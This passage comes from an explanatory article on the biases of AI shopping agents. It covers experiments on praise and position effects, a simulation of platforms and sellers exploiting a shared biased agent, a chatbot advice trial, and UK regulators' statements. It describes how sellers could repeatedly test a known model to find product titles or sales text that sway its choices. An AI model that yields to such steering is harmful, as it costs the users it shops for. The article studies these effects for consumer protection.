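Mini made this mistake only in the search for sources, where it chose the unsuitable tool 43% of the time when the tool was praised and never when it wasn't. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much it was praised. The errors were most common when the model had to convert units or when the tool fell only slightly short. Praise seems to influence the models' choices when checking a tool's suitability takes some work.

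Wang separated numerical limits from wrong regions after seeing the data, so the distinction needs to be tested on new data. Larger models may also do better. In an earlier exploratory test with looser limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the weaker tool 28% of the time, compared with 75% to 100% for three other models. But the weaker tool in that test was still useful, returning 5 search results instead of 10.

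A directory could reduce the errors by listing limits in separate fields and hiding the sales text. Doing both raised nano's correct choices on the numerical tasks from 49% to 88%. Most of the gain came from removing the praise, since nano already chose correctly 84% of the time from ordinary prose without it.

Users will usually notice when an email doesn't go out. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that agents in a test by Visa failed nearly half the time on tasks such as buying a television. Users will also notice many of these failures, which need not involve any choice bias.

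A poor deal is harder to notice when an agent makes it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded employees' belongings and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel experiment that participants weren't told about, some people had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had a smaller Claude model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with the stronger model got better deals, and that those with the weaker one did not notice they had done worse. The cause was bargaining skill, not bias, but a user who sees only the final purchase, and not the rejected options, would find a biased choice just as hard to spot.

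### When many users share one model

If a misleading badge sways one in ten people, a seller can expect about 100 extra sales from 1,000 shoppers, and differences in how people shop limit the damage. If those 1,000 people all give the same request to one model, their errors are correlated instead of partly cancelling out. The seller may then get nearly all of the sales or almost none, depending on whether the badge changes the model's top choice.

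Allouah and colleagues found that if shoppers delegated all their purchases, sales would concentrate on a few products and some brands would sell nothing. Different models favoured different products, so sales would be less concentrated if shoppers used several models.

A shared model is also easier to study. Sellers already test their pages on customers, but this takes time and visitors. A seller who knows which model customers use can test it thousands of times before publishing anything. Suppose the effects of 20 possible product titles on the model's choices vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A title picked at random would gain nothing on average, but the best of the 20 would typically gain about 5.6 points, so a seller could profit from the model's quirks even if they didn't favour anyone in particular.

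Sharing a model also has an advantage, because a developer who removes a bias from it protects all its users at once, which no campaign to educate shoppers could do.

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulates what could happen when a shopping platform and its sellers both learn to exploit a biased agent. The platform decides how to rank products, which ones get badges and whether to show decoys. Six sellers of different quality decide how aggressively to word their descriptions and how much to pay for a better position. The agent gives product i the score

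U_i = αq_i − βp_i + B_i

where q_i is quality, p_i is price, α and β are the weights on them, and B_i is the total effect of position, badges, sales language and decoys. The scores become choice probabilities by the same rule that a language model uses to choose its next token.

The platform and sellers learn by trial and error for 20,000 rounds, gradually repeating whatever has earned them the most. They never communicate, and none of them needs to know that the agent is biased. Affonso calls the result collusion because the platform and sellers' separate interests lead them to exploit the same weakness. The table shows consumer surplus (the quality of the chosen product minus its price), averaged over 100 simulations.

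| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both the platform and the sellers learn, shoppers lose more than twice the 17.4% that the two effects would add up to, because the platform sells the best positions and sales language works best there. Without a cooperating platform, persuasive sellers help shoppers in the simulation, because the best products earn the highest margins and their sellers can spend the most on descriptions. In a real market, a seller of poor goods at a high markup could spend just as much.

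Position bias alone caused a loss of 29.4%, while decoys alone caused almost none, so the platform's ranking was the main source of harm. When Affonso held the ranking fixed and let only the sellers learn, the sellers' efforts left shoppers 7% to 9% better off if quality counted for at least a third of the ranking, but cut consumer surplus by 69% if payment alone determined the ranking.

The exact losses depend on strong assumptions. The simulated agent is a formula, not a language model, its biases never change, and it always buys something from the only platform. Affonso set the effect of position at eight to ten times that of ordinary differences in quality and price, based on the ACES experiments. But for GPT-4o, first place was worth only 1% of the price when two products were otherwise identical, and the user of such an agent would probably lose much less. The simulation gives a plausible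 account of how sellers and platforms could exploit a shared bias without planning to, but its 37% figure is not a forecast.

### The mistakes people would make themselves

A biased agent can still be an improvement on a shopper who is also biased. To judge an agent fairly, we should compare it with the choice the user would have made alone and the time that choice would have taken.

In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies behavioural research to policy, tested whether AI advice corrects people's own biases. BIT gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States a series of decisions. One group had no help. A second had to send at least one message to a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Flash before answering. A third could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and a fourth had to use a version that only encouraged them to reflect.

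| Effect | No chatbot | Had to consult chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the median estimate of daily US births when the anchor was 50,000 instead of 100 | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Extra people who kept a worse meeting room because they had already paid $300 for it instead of $30 | 29 points | 16 points |
| Extra people who switched to a less punctual route after one bad journey on the better one | 32 points | 10 points |

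Without the chatbot, the anchoring index was about 0.48, very close to the human benchmark of 0.49, even though the question described the anchor as random. With the chatbot, it was 0.04. But the number of births per day is a published figure, about 9,900, which a chatbot can give if it knows it. The trial doesn't show that a chatbot would protect someone from an anchor when there is no published answer, as with the value of a used bicycle.

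The decoy result was the opposite. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print edition. The decoy was a print-only subscription at the same price as the expensive one. It had no effect on people without the chatbot, but it made people who had consulted the chatbot more likely to choose the expensive subscription.

BIT found a likely reason in the chatbot's answers. The chatbot had learned the names of the biases but drew the wrong conclusions from them. With the decoy present, it could identify the decoy, warn that it pushes people towards the expensive subscription, and then recommend that subscription as the logical choice. Without the decoy, the chatbot sometimes called the higher price an anchor and steered people towards the cheap option.

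These results match the pattern in models' own choices, where biases fade on questions with a right answer and persist on questions of preference. The figures are uncertain, though, because 94% of the people without a chatbot finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to use one. Impatient people, who are perhaps more prone to snap judgements, may have dropped out. The benefit also didn't last, as the groups did not differ significantly when everyone later faced a new decoy and a new sunk cost without help. Participants also made the final choice themselves, so the trial tested advice rather than delegation.

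In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) compare advice with delegation in a mathematical model. Shoppers in the model give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out among the products they are comparing. Without AI, a shopper compares the two products a platform stocks. An AI system also has access to a third product, sold elsewhere. It either recommends the two best products for that shopper, who then compares them, or picks the best one for the shopper to approve.

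The invented numbers below show how accurate advice can hurt.

| Product | Value to the shopper | Price without AI | Price with an AI shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $60 | $55 |
| B | $80 | not on the platform | $42 |
| C | $40 | $30 | $25 |

Without AI, the shopper compares A with C and buys A, which is worth $100 to them and costs $60, for a gain of $40. The AI system correctly ranks A first and B second and shows both. Next to C, A cost $30 more for $60 of extra value. Next to B, it costs $13 more for only $20 of extra value, so its higher price stands out. Suppose the shopper now counts quality at 60% of its true value. A seems to offer 60 − 55 = $5 and B seems to offer 48 − 42 = $6, so the shopper buys B. The real gain is 80 − 42 = $38, $2 less than without AI, even though A is still available and its price has fallen to $55. At the same prices, an agent that chose for the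 shopper would buy A, for a gain of 100 − 55 = $45.

Guo and colleagues show, however, that delegation can make the better products more expensive. Shoppers who undervalue differences in quality keep prices down, because sellers can't charge them fully for a better product. When an agent values quality correctly, sellers can charge more. In some markets the higher prices outweigh the better choices, and shoppers as a group do worse than they would without AI.

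Guo and colleagues model an agent that knows exactly what each shopper wants and has no biases, whereas Affonso's agent has fixed biases that nobody corrects. Real agents fall between the two. Guo and colleagues therefore describe the most that delegation could improve a shopper's judgement, and a user who gives vague instructions to a biased language model should expect less.

### What consumer authorities have said

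The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published a report on AI agents and consumers and guidance for businesses on 9 March 2026. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary, *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), both documents make clear that consumer law applies to an AI agent's actions in the same way as a person's.

The CMA's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, tells businesses that they are as responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and ordered to compensate customers. The CMA also gives the example of a personal agent that monitors prices, negotiates offers, switches providers and makes purchases. The law firm Ashurst notes that the example covers benefits,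 such as saving time and mental effort, as well as legal risks.

By the autumn, such agents were about to reach the British public. The CMA works with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October, the DRCF issued *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what it expects of companies that launch these agents.

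Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November. The same day, the CMA (2026) said that personal agents could offer significant benefits, and that companies must treat people fairly, protect their interests and act in good faith. A company's description of its agent must be clear and must not mislead customers or leave out key information.

These duties fit some of the biases better than others. A seller who invents a discount is misleading customers whether a person or an agent reads the page. Decoys and list order are harder to object to, because a decoy is a real product at its real price, and some product has to come first in a list. Competition law may not help either. Affonso points out that enforcement against collusion typically requires evidence of coordination, and the platform and sellers in the simulation never coordinate.

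The duty to disclose key information might also cover biases that a company knows its agent has. Customers would arguably want to be told that an agent favours the top row of a page or accepts the first offer it receives. To enforce such a duty, an authority would need to measure these biases. Allouah and colleagues suggest monitoring agents with a mock shop like theirs, and an authority could repeat the test after every update, since updates can change a model's biases.
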